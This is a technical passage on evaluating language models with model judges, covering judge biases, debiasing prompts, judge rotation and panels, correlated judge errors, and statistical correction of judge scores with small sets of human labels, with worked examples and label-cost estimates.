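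Soumik used 400 pairs of responses from MT-Bench with human preferences, 200 pairs from LLMBar in which the worse response is superficially appealing, and 375 pairs built to measure individual biases. The table shows how often five judges agreed with people on the MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
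| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

With 20 comparisons against the plain prompt, about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. In a regression analysis, three gains remained significant: the combination for Claude (11.5 points) and Flash (7.5), and step-by-step reasoning for Claude (7.3). Under McNemar's test, which uses only pairs where one strategy was right and the other wrong, only the two gains from the combination remained significant.

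Flash with the combination cost about $0.001 per evaluation, and Claude about $0.015. Flash's 1.5-point lead is a difference of six pairs out of 400, too few to show that it is the better judge. But because Flash costs a fifteenth as much, it is preferable even if it is only about as good as Claude.

Part of Flash's gain probably comes from calling more ties. People called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, while Flash with the plain prompt called only 17, so it could have agreed with people on at most 320 pairs, or 80%. With the combination, Flash called 65 ties, which raises that limit to 92%. Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50, so better reasoning is a more likely explanation for its improvement.

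On LLMBar, one response is always clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. Using both orders lowered the agreement of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the combination lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%. If every question has a right answer, the evaluator should therefore send contradictory verdicts to another judge or a person instead of recording them as ties.

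### Formatting, length and order

On most of the purpose-built pairs, a fair judge should call a tie. Soumik measured each bias as

bias = share of verdicts for the response with the feature − share for the other response

A judge that picks the formatted response 80% of the time, the plain one 10% and neither 10% has a bias of 0.7.

| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
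| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Headings and lists may make an answer easier to read. To test this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 responses, and picked the formatted one 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap is large.

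A judge can agree more with people while its biases stay the same or grow. The combination that most increased Claude's agreement also moved its formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length bias from −0.12 to 0.14. Step-by-step reasoning lowered formatting bias to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to 0.26. An evaluator should measure a judge's biases again after changing its prompt.

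Position bias was at most 0.04 in all five judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found much stronger order effects in four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Reversing the order changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Choosing at random would change it in 50%, so these judges must often have chosen by position.

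Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but so does the test, because Soumik's position pairs contain two identical responses, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, using both orders raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, so it must have contradicted itself fairly often. Using both orders cancels a pure preference for one position but turns every contradiction into a tie. If a judge contradicts itself on half the pairs, the evaluator pays for two judgments on each of those pairs and learns nothing from them about which model is better.

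### Warnings and self-criticism

A prompt can also name a bias for the judge to avoid, or the judge can check its verdict for that bias and then decide again. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, using 500 examples for each of seven biases. For three of the biases, they had a language model make the wrong answer more tempting and the right one less so, for instance by adding invented citations to the wrong answer.

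The figures in the table are averages over the three judges. They show the share of correct verdicts, except for order, where they show the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Order | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Majority opinion | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Positive emotion | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
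| Citation of authorities | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b's consistency between orders. A warning improved 13 combinations and made 7 worse, including formatting for all three judges, although by less than one point. Soumik recommends either telling judges to ignore formatting or making it uniform before grading. Given these results, uniform formatting is the safer choice.

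The warning worked better against invented authorities. With the standard prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 authority examples wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors, and self-criticism corrected only 28. Claude typically identified the citation as false but still called its verdict unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question.

In the tests for authority, confidence and formatting, the feature meant to sway the judge is always in the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with citations would get a perfect score on the authority test, but it would also penalize well-sourced answers in a real evaluation. A fair test would also include pairs in which the better response has the citations.

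Self-criticism is less effective when the evaluator doesn't know which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias," its accuracy on the length test rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. Accuracy reached 98.6% when they named the bias and 97.8% when they listed all seven biases, so a list is a sensible default. Telling Claude that the verdict under review came from another model changed the results by at most 0.8 points. This is reassuring because Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own.

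Self-criticism costs more than a warning because it requires extra calls. Asking the judge for a separate verdict on each quality, as Yang and colleagues did, is another fix that needs only one judge.

### Rotating judges over the questions

A second judge can be just as biased as the first, but often in a different direction. Zhu and colleagues proposed CyclicJudge, which gives each judge a different share of the questions, so that using several judges costs no more than using one.

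Five judges graded every response in a set with ten responses to each MT-Bench question, so that the sources of variation could be separated. Differences between the judges' average scores across the whole set count as judge variance, differences between questions as question variance, and differences between responses to the same question as response variance. The rest is residual variance, which includes a judge's unusual scores on particular questions.

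Suppose judge A scores 1 point above the panel's average, B scores at the average, and C scores 1 point below it. They take turns over six questions.

| Question | Panel's average score | Judge | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | A | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | B | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | C | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | A | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | B | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | C | 6 |
| **Average** | **7** | | **7** |

The rotation gives the panel's average of 7 with six calls, while having every judge grade everything takes 18 calls. Judge A alone would give an average of 8, and judge C alone would give 6. If the evaluator assigned judges at random and happened to pick A three times, B twice and C once, the average would be 7.33.

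With more money, the evaluator can collect several responses to each question. For n questions, P judges and b judge calls per question, the variance of a model's score, apart from question variance, is

All judges grade each response: (P × response variance + residual variance) / (nb)

A random judge grades each response: (response variance + judge variance + residual variance) / (nb)

Judges rotate: (response variance + residual variance) / (nb)

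For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the response, judge and residual variances were 0.27, 0.95 and 1.49. With five judges, the numerators are 2.82 when all five grade the same response, 2.70 for random assignment and 1.75 for rotation, so rotation has about 35% less variance than random assignment. Grading the same response five times is inefficient because it gives no information about how much the model's responses vary. But the formulas count only judge calls. With five calls per question, rotation also needs five responses from the tested model, which can cost more than the grading if the responses are long.

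Even when each question gets only one response, having every judge grade every response adds little precision. With 80 questions and Qwen's question variance of 1.53, the standard error is about 0.20 points when the judges rotate and 0.16 when all five grade each response, which takes five times as many calls.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each method's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's. With five calls per MT-Bench question, the two differed in 51% of trials with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all judges on each response and 20% with rotation. With 50 calls per question, the rate fell to 0.2% for rotation but stayed around 50% for the single judge. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support sessions, all three ways of using several judges eliminated these differences.

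Rotation cancels only a judge's average strictness. If every third question is about programming, judge C in the example would grade all the programming questions, so the evaluator has to shuffle the questions first. Measuring each judge's strictness once and subtracting it from later scores would not be a safe alternative, because strictness can change between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

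### Who belongs on the panel

If one of five judges gives its own model an extra point, that model's panel average rises by 0.2 points, and rotation does not correct this. Barring judges from grading their own responses prevents this but can create a new bias when judges differ in strictness. In the example with three judges, only A and B would grade C's model, and their average is 0.5 points above the panel's. Only B and C would grade A's model, and their average is 0.5 points below the panel's. If the two models were equally good, their scores would still differ by a full point, so the evaluator also has to adjust for each judge's strictness.

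Excluding a model from judging its own responses may not be enough to prevent bias, because Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favored responses from other models in their own family. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the three other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have suggested a bias of 16 points, mostly because Qwen's responses were better. Changing the members of a panel balanced across families altered the results of 18.5% of individual comparisons.

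### Models that question and grade one another

In some systems, models write the questions, answer them and grade the responses. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system on 15 models. One model writes the opening questions, and two contestants debate each question over three rounds. They answer, criticize each other's responses and ask follow-up questions meant to expose a weakness. Five of the highest-ranked models from outside the contestants' families judge the debate. Each judge gives a verdict, reads the others' verdicts and may change its own before the majority decides.

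Each model debates only about log₂(n) of the n models, chosen from those with similar ratings, to save money. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena, both for the first nine models and for all 15. With nine models, the correlation fell from 0.917 to 0.883 without the judges' discussion and to 0.867 without the debates.

These differences are small. Spearman's correlation, the measure used here, depends on the squared differences between two rankings:

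ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For nine models, the three correlations correspond to sums of 10, 14 and 16. Swapping two adjacent models that are otherwise ranked correctly adds 2 to the sum, so the discussion improved the ranking by the equivalent of two such swaps. It also raised how often two judges agreed from 53% to 64%, but judges who have read one another's verdicts can agree on a wrong verdict.

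In *LLM-Crowdsourced*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models take turns writing a difficult question with a reference answer. The other seven answered it, and every model graded all the responses except its own. The test still needed some human work, because at least three people reviewed each question, and they found none faulty.

Because models skip their own questions, each model takes a slightly different test. In programming, the average scores on the eight questions ranged from about 58 to 77 out of 100, so skipping the hardest question instead of the easiest raises a model's expected average by about 2.6 points. This difference matters only when models' scores are close, since overall scores ranged from 53.8 for o3-mini to 86.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

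Guo and colleagues report a consistency of 74.85% between the judges' top choices. They also report that the results generally resemble Chatbot Arena's, but they don't give a correlation. o1 and o3-mini ranked near the bottom in mathematics, which is surprising for models trained to reason at length. Consistency between judges can't show whether that ranking is correct.

AutoBench gives better-rated models more influence. Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBench*, ran it with 12 open models for 40 rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen model writes a task, and all the models rate it. If the ratings are high enough, every model responds and grades every response, including its own. The weight of each judge in the next round is

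weight = judge's average score so far as a contestant / sum of all models' average scores

A model that averages 4.5 therefore has 1.5 times the influence of one that averages 3. This weighting assumes that models that answer well also judge well, and how well a model answers is itself measured by the other models' approval. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that such a system can become an "echo chamber."

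The AutoBench ranking correlated at 0.78 with MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with GPQA. When gpt-oss-20b was the only judge, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. An earlier public run with 33 models had a reported correlation of 0.87 with Chatbot Arena.

| System | Writes the questions | Grades the responses | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Arena | One model, with follow-ups from the contestants | Five top models from other families | 0.92 |
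| LLM-Crowdsourced | Each model in turn | All models except the one that responded | None reported |
| AutoBench | A randomly chosen model | All models, with weights | 0.87 |

Chatbot Arena records what users like, which is not always what is correct. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that its users tend to favor long responses, lists and emojis, so judges with the same preferences could match its ranking well and still be biased. A better check is to compare judges' scores with accuracy on questions that have known answers. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study of peer assessment among 12 models, reports a correlation of 0.90 between peer scores and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' scores for themselves correlated at only 0.54 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that peers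 can rank models that differ clearly in ability, though these public questions may have been in the models' training data.

### Errors that all the judges share

Silencer's pool of author models cannot remove mistakes that all the authors make, and panels of judges have the same limitation. If K judges grade a response, the error of their average is

average error = shared error + (sum of individual errors) / K

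Suppose every judge gives a model 0.5 points too many because of its formatting, and each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. When the scores of K judges are averaged, the standard deviation of the independent error is 1/√K points. It falls from 1 point with one judge to 0.5 with four and 0.2 with 25, but the average is still 0.5 points too high.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of k is

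effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. A hundred judges with the same correlation would provide 2.5 effective votes, and no number could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 examples, but independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on any of the four datasets Kohli tested.

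The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Panels are still useful because an evaluator without human labels can't know which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy was 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many examples on which people disagreed. But a test with pairs of chatbot responses also gave only 2.0 effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar overlap in grading against a rubric. Jev, the decision model that Subramanian also tested, was confidently wrong in 83 cases, and in 82 of them the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

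Adding many more judges hardly helps. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 judges had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Choosing judges that make different mistakes worked better. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two and raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Evidently, a weaker judge can add more to a panel than a strong one that repeats the others' errors. But the gains were small, and the search relied on human labels to identify the correct verdicts.

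## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

With human labels on a sample of responses, an evaluator can measure and subtract an error that all the judges on a panel make, which the panel itself cannot remove. The judge still grades every response, so the evaluator pays for only a limited number of human labels. The number needed depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones, and the saving is modest for the strongest models.

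### The correction and its precision

The standard method, known as prediction-powered inference, has three steps:

1. The judge grades all of the tested model's responses.
2. People grade a random subset of the same responses.
3. The evaluator adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on that subset to the judge's average score.

With 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the estimator is

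corrected score = J + (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − jᵢ)

J is the judge's average over the N responses without human labels, n is the number of labeled responses, and hᵢ and jᵢ are the human and judge verdicts on labeled response i. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 10,000 unlabeled responses. On the 200 labeled responses, the judge accepts 166 and people accept 156. The average of hᵢ − jᵢ is −10/200, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected score is 79%.

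*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. Fewer labels only make it less precise. The labeled subset has to be random, though. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people who review only known disagreements will miss the mistakes that a judge shares with other automated checks.

A poor judge can make the corrected score less precise than the human labels alone. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the judge a weight λ:

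corrected score = h̄ + λ × (J − j̄)

where h̄ and j̄ are the average human and judge verdicts on the labeled subset. With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If judge verdicts are plentiful, J has almost no random error, so the variance of the corrected score is that of h̄ − λj̄:

variance = (Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, j) + λ² Var(j)) / n

It is smallest when λ = Cov(h, j) / Var(j). Substituting this value gives

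variance = (Var(h) − Cov(h, j)² / Var(j)) / n = (1 − r²) × Var(h) / n

where r is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. Since Var(h)/n is the variance from human labels alone, the label saving factor is 1/(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Variance compared with labels alone | Label saving factor | Labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.96 | 510 |
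| 0.9 | 19% | 5.26 | 190 |

These factors assume many more judge verdicts than human labels. The general formula replaces r² with r² × N/(N + n), where n is the number of responses with human labels and N is the number with only judge verdicts. If a round has only 2,500 responses per model and people label 500 of them, a correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 1.64 instead of 1.96.

### High agreement can save nothing

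Evaluators usually report how often a judge agrees with people, but this figure is a poor guide to r. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts a random 90% of its responses. The judge agrees with the truth 82% of the time and its average score equals the model's true accuracy, yet r is zero and the evaluator needs as many human labels as without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that such a judge can exist at any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

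High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that is right 85% of the time can score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the key for MMLU, and the order of the top ten models changed considerably. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact.

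### The factor-of-two limit

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues says that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. It has four assumptions:

- Responses are either right or wrong, and the judge's verdicts are also binary.
- The human labels are correct and cover a random sample.
- The correction uses only the verdicts and does not model individual questions.
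- The judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's true score.

The first part of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no correction of this kind can give a lower variance than the weighted one above. The rest of the proof must show that r² cannot exceed one half.

If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 80 of the responses correctly, the judge at best rejects all 20 wrong responses and 20 right ones. The 60 responses it accepts are then all right, and half of the 40 it rejects are right. The variance of correctness is zero among the accepted responses and 0.25 among the rejected ones, which make up 40% of the total. The remaining variance is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without the judge, which gives a label saving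 factor of 0.16/0.10 = 1.6.

The same reasoning works for any model with a true score of b. Let R be the chance that a response is right, given the judge's verdict. The remaining variance is the average of R(1 − R), which is at least half the average of the smaller of R and 1 − R. That second average is the error rate of the best guess anyone could make from the verdict. Since the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such guess beats always guessing "right," which is wrong with a chance of 1 − b. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, and dividing by the original variance, b(1 − b), gives

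1 − r² ≥ 1/(2b)

so the label saving factor is at most 2b. This is 1.6 for a model that scores 80% and 1.9 for one that scores 95%, and it never exceeds 2.

The limit matters most for the strongest models because they are often at least as good as any available judge. Many of the judge's rejections are then mistakes, and only a person can tell which. A weak model is much easier to grade. If it is right half the time and the judge grades both right and wrong responses with 95% accuracy, r is 0.9 and the factor is 5.3. More generally, a judge that makes half as many errors as the tested model raises the limit from 2 to 4.

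In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, and the factor exceeded 2 only when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it stayed below 2 for all six models. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, instead of its final choice, raised the factor, but it was still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects did not help much, and when Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only six of them.

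The theorem applies to new models as well as these old ones, and the models' age matters less than whether its fourth assumption holds. In the MMLU experiments, the judge had to answer each question itself, so grading was as hard as solving. Grading is easier with a reliable answer key, as on LLMEval-Fair, where GPT-4o's average kappa with experts was about 0.90. For right-or-wrong grading in which the judge and the experts accept equally many responses, this would mean r = 0.9 and a factor of about 5. The human labelers then have to check the key too, or the correction will preserve the key's errors.

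The theorem also applies to cheap human graders when an evaluator corrects their grades with expert labels. The majority vote of crowdworkers can replace at most half of the expert labels if it is less accurate than the tested model.

### The number and price of the labels

For a model that scores about 80%, a margin of error of 2 points at 95% confidence requires

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 1,537 labels

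If three annotators each spend two to three minutes on a response and earn $25 an hour, each label costs $2.50 to $3.75.

| Method | Labels | Cost per tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,537 | $3,843 to $5,764 |
| Judge at the general limit (factor 2) | 769 | $1,923 to $2,884 |
| Judge at the limit for a score of 80% (factor 1.6) | 961 | $2,403 to $3,604 |
| Judge with r = 0.9 | 292 | $730 to $1,095 |

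An evaluator whose judge is no better than the tested model should budget for at least 961 labels, because 769 would be too few at a score of 80%. Saving 576 labels is worth $1,440 to $2,160, minus the cost of the judge.

The assumed wage is within the $14 to $30 an hour paid in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), where three annotators graded each text. Actual prices vary widely with the task. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each graded 3,600 responses in about six hours for a $75 gift card, or roughly two cents per verdict. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (2023), a grader took about six minutes to assess a response on five or six criteria and earned $35.50 an hour, so three graders would cost $10.65 per response. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500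 an hour for oncologists, whose tasks sometimes take several hours. At $500 an hour and one hour per response, 769 labels from a single oncologist would cost $384,500.

A judge may save even less when the aim is to compare two models. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the relationship for two versions of a model that answer the same questions. If the judge's error rates and the variances are the same for both,

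F(comparison) − 1 = (F(single score) − 1) × (1 − a) / (1 − e)

where F is the label saving factor, a is the correlation between the two versions' results and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If F is 2 for a single score, a is 0.6 and e is 0.2, the factor for the comparison is only 1.5. Two versions of a model tend to succeed on the same questions, so there are few differences for the judge to detect. In Li's experiment on coding tasks, where automated tests supplied the reference verdicts, adding a judge to 80 labeled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as 11% more labels would have done.

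### Getting more from the same labels

One option is to use the labels to improve the judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trains a small probe to read a preference from the judge's internal signals instead of its final verdict. With the same 256 human labels, the probe beat both a majority vote over five verdicts and a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position. It also beat a judge retrained on the same 3,349 labels. But the probe is specific to the kind of data it was trained on, so a new type of question may require new labels.

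In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead bound the judge's error rates. They use the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad responses and how often it wrongly flags good ones, with a 75% credible interval for each rate. If the judge caught 40 of 50 bad responses, for example, the first interval would run from roughly 72% to 85%. They then find the failure rate that best fits all the human and judge verdicts while both error rates stay within their intervals. The intervals rule out implausible error rates that might otherwise fit a small set of labels.

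The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other corrections. When Shen and colleagues grouped responses by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group, the reduction reached about 23% for a classifier of toxic comments and over 30% for unsafe chatbot responses. Achieving a 30% reduction by adding labels alone would take about 43% more of them. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

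Because the bounds introduce a small bias, the theorem of Dorner and colleagues doesn't rule out these gains. If the bounds are wrong and stay fixed, adding labels doesn't remove the bias, and an unbiased correction eventually becomes more accurate. When the tested model rarely fails, a wrong bound on false alarms causes the most error. The main experiments tested weak models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Alpaca-7B, with much larger judges, so they are weak evidence of how much the method would help with a frontier model.

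### When the judge's bias cannot be identified

Some corrections try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long responses, without any human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons between responses often cannot reveal how large the bias is. In the usual model, the judge's preference depends on each response's apparent quality:

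apparent quality = true quality + c × length

where c is the strength of the length preference. Suppose a long response has an apparent quality of 3 and a short one has 2. The two may be equally good, with length adding 1 to the long response, or the long one may really be better. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 48 sets of real judge verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

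A program can estimate c from such data only by making an assumption, usually that length and true quality are unrelated. This assumption was reasonable for the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, where the worse response is often longer. On one subset, a correction that Xu and colleagues fitted with human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%.

The same assumption made results worse where longer responses were better. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality scores, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, which contains GPT-4's rankings of chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction started to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

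Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected results agree with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected results do. With ten or more labels, this test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials used only 60 sets of responses, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With 40 labels, the test switched on a useful correction only 59% of the time.

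The other solution is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Because both versions have the same true quality, any consistent preference must come from the length. This needs no human labels, but someone has to check that the longer version adds nothing of value. The correction made no difference for most of the frontier judges in the study because they already ranked the responses correctly.

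### Corrections that turn real differences into ties

Telling a judge to ignore a superficial feature can also make it ignore real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with 100 pairs of answers to questions that require several facts. Both answers in a pair reached the right conclusion, but one had citations and left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence, while the other was complete but had no citations. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

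When a prompt told the judge to put correctness first, it picked the better answer less often. The rate fell to 71.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for DeepSeek V4-Flash, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The strictest prompt, which required a tie when answers were equally correct, lowered the rate to 11% for Claude, 15% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.5. That prompt was an extreme test, but the drops under the milder prompt are large enough to matter in practice.

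An evaluator could easily miss that the strict prompts reduce accuracy on pairs with moderate differences. The prompts eliminated the preference for worse answers with citations, which GPT-5.5 had chosen in 50.5% of one set of close pairs, and accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was clearly wrong. Human labels on pairs with moderate differences would reveal the loss. Those labels would also correlate less with the judge's choices, so a prompt that removes bias can increase the number of labels needed for the statistical correction.

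Zhao and colleagues recovered 96.5% to 100% of the correct preferences by splitting the job into two calls. The first removes the citation style but records the answer, its reasoning and any missing support, and the second compares these records. The two calls together cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call may do much of the judging, since it lists the missing support.

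### Why each round needs new labels

The correction measures the judge's average error on one model's responses to one set of questions. A new round changes the questions and usually the models, so the old correction may no longer apply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends repeating the calibration whenever the subject, grading rubric, response format or model generation changes.

Li tested what happens when an evaluator reuses a judge's error rates on an older agent to correct a newer agent's score. Three judges graded 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with the benchmark's own tests as the standard. The correction raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be faults in the tests, but this is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

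The correction that Li reused works from error rates:

corrected score = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Suppose both agents solve 50% of the problems, and the judge accepts 80% of right solutions from either one. It accepts 40% of the older agent's wrong solutions but 50% of the newer agent's, because they look more convincing. The newer agent's uncorrected score is 65%, 5 points above the older agent's. Correcting it with the older agent's rates gives (0.65 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. The 5-point gap becomes a 12.5-point error because the correction divides by 0.40, the small difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions.

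This kind of change seems to be common. Li found that judges accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents, even after allowing for task difficulty. Regrading an old set of labeled responses would not reveal this, because regrading only shows whether the judge has changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a similar failure between models in the same round. Using one set of error rates for two models produced a confident estimate that the better one was worse. The estimator with separate labels for each model avoids this problem, but the number of label sets it needs grows with the number of models.

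*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 413 business questions, shows how much the corrections can differ and how hard it is to get new labels. For the benchmark, 47 experts wrote the questions and graded responses from six models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro graded the responses too. The table shows the average share of each question's checklist that the responses fulfilled.

| Tested model | Experts | Judge | Correction in points |
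|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 61.9% | 61.0% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 51.1% | +7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 47.1% | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 39.9% | +7.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 34.5% | +8.4 |
| Mistral Large | 37.8% | 27.2% | +10.6 |

The judge put the models in the same order as the experts did, so it would have been good enough for ranking them. But applying Mistral Large's correction to Fable 5 would overstate Fable 5's score by almost 10 points, and nobody can know in advance what correction a seventh model would need.

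The experts spent more than 4,000 hours on grading. Two experts graded each response, and each expert took about five hours to assess the six responses to a question. At that rate, grading a seventh model on all 413 questions would take about 690 hours, and even grading half of its responses would take about 345. Arnal and colleagues note that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the original experts become unavailable over time, and that a new group would give different scores.

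The second problem is serious because the experts often disagreed. The correlation between two experts' scores for the same response was 0.52 with the checklist and only 0.29 with the rubric. If different people provide the labels in the next round, a change in the corrected score may come from the graders instead of the models. The evaluator can check this by having the new experts regrade some of the old responses, which adds to the cost of the round.

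## Using questions that a program can generate or check

If code can grade the responses, evaluators don't need a judge model or the human labels required to identify its errors. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, run code written by the model on test inputs, or count the words in a summary. If the program can also write the questions, it can produce a new test at almost no cost.

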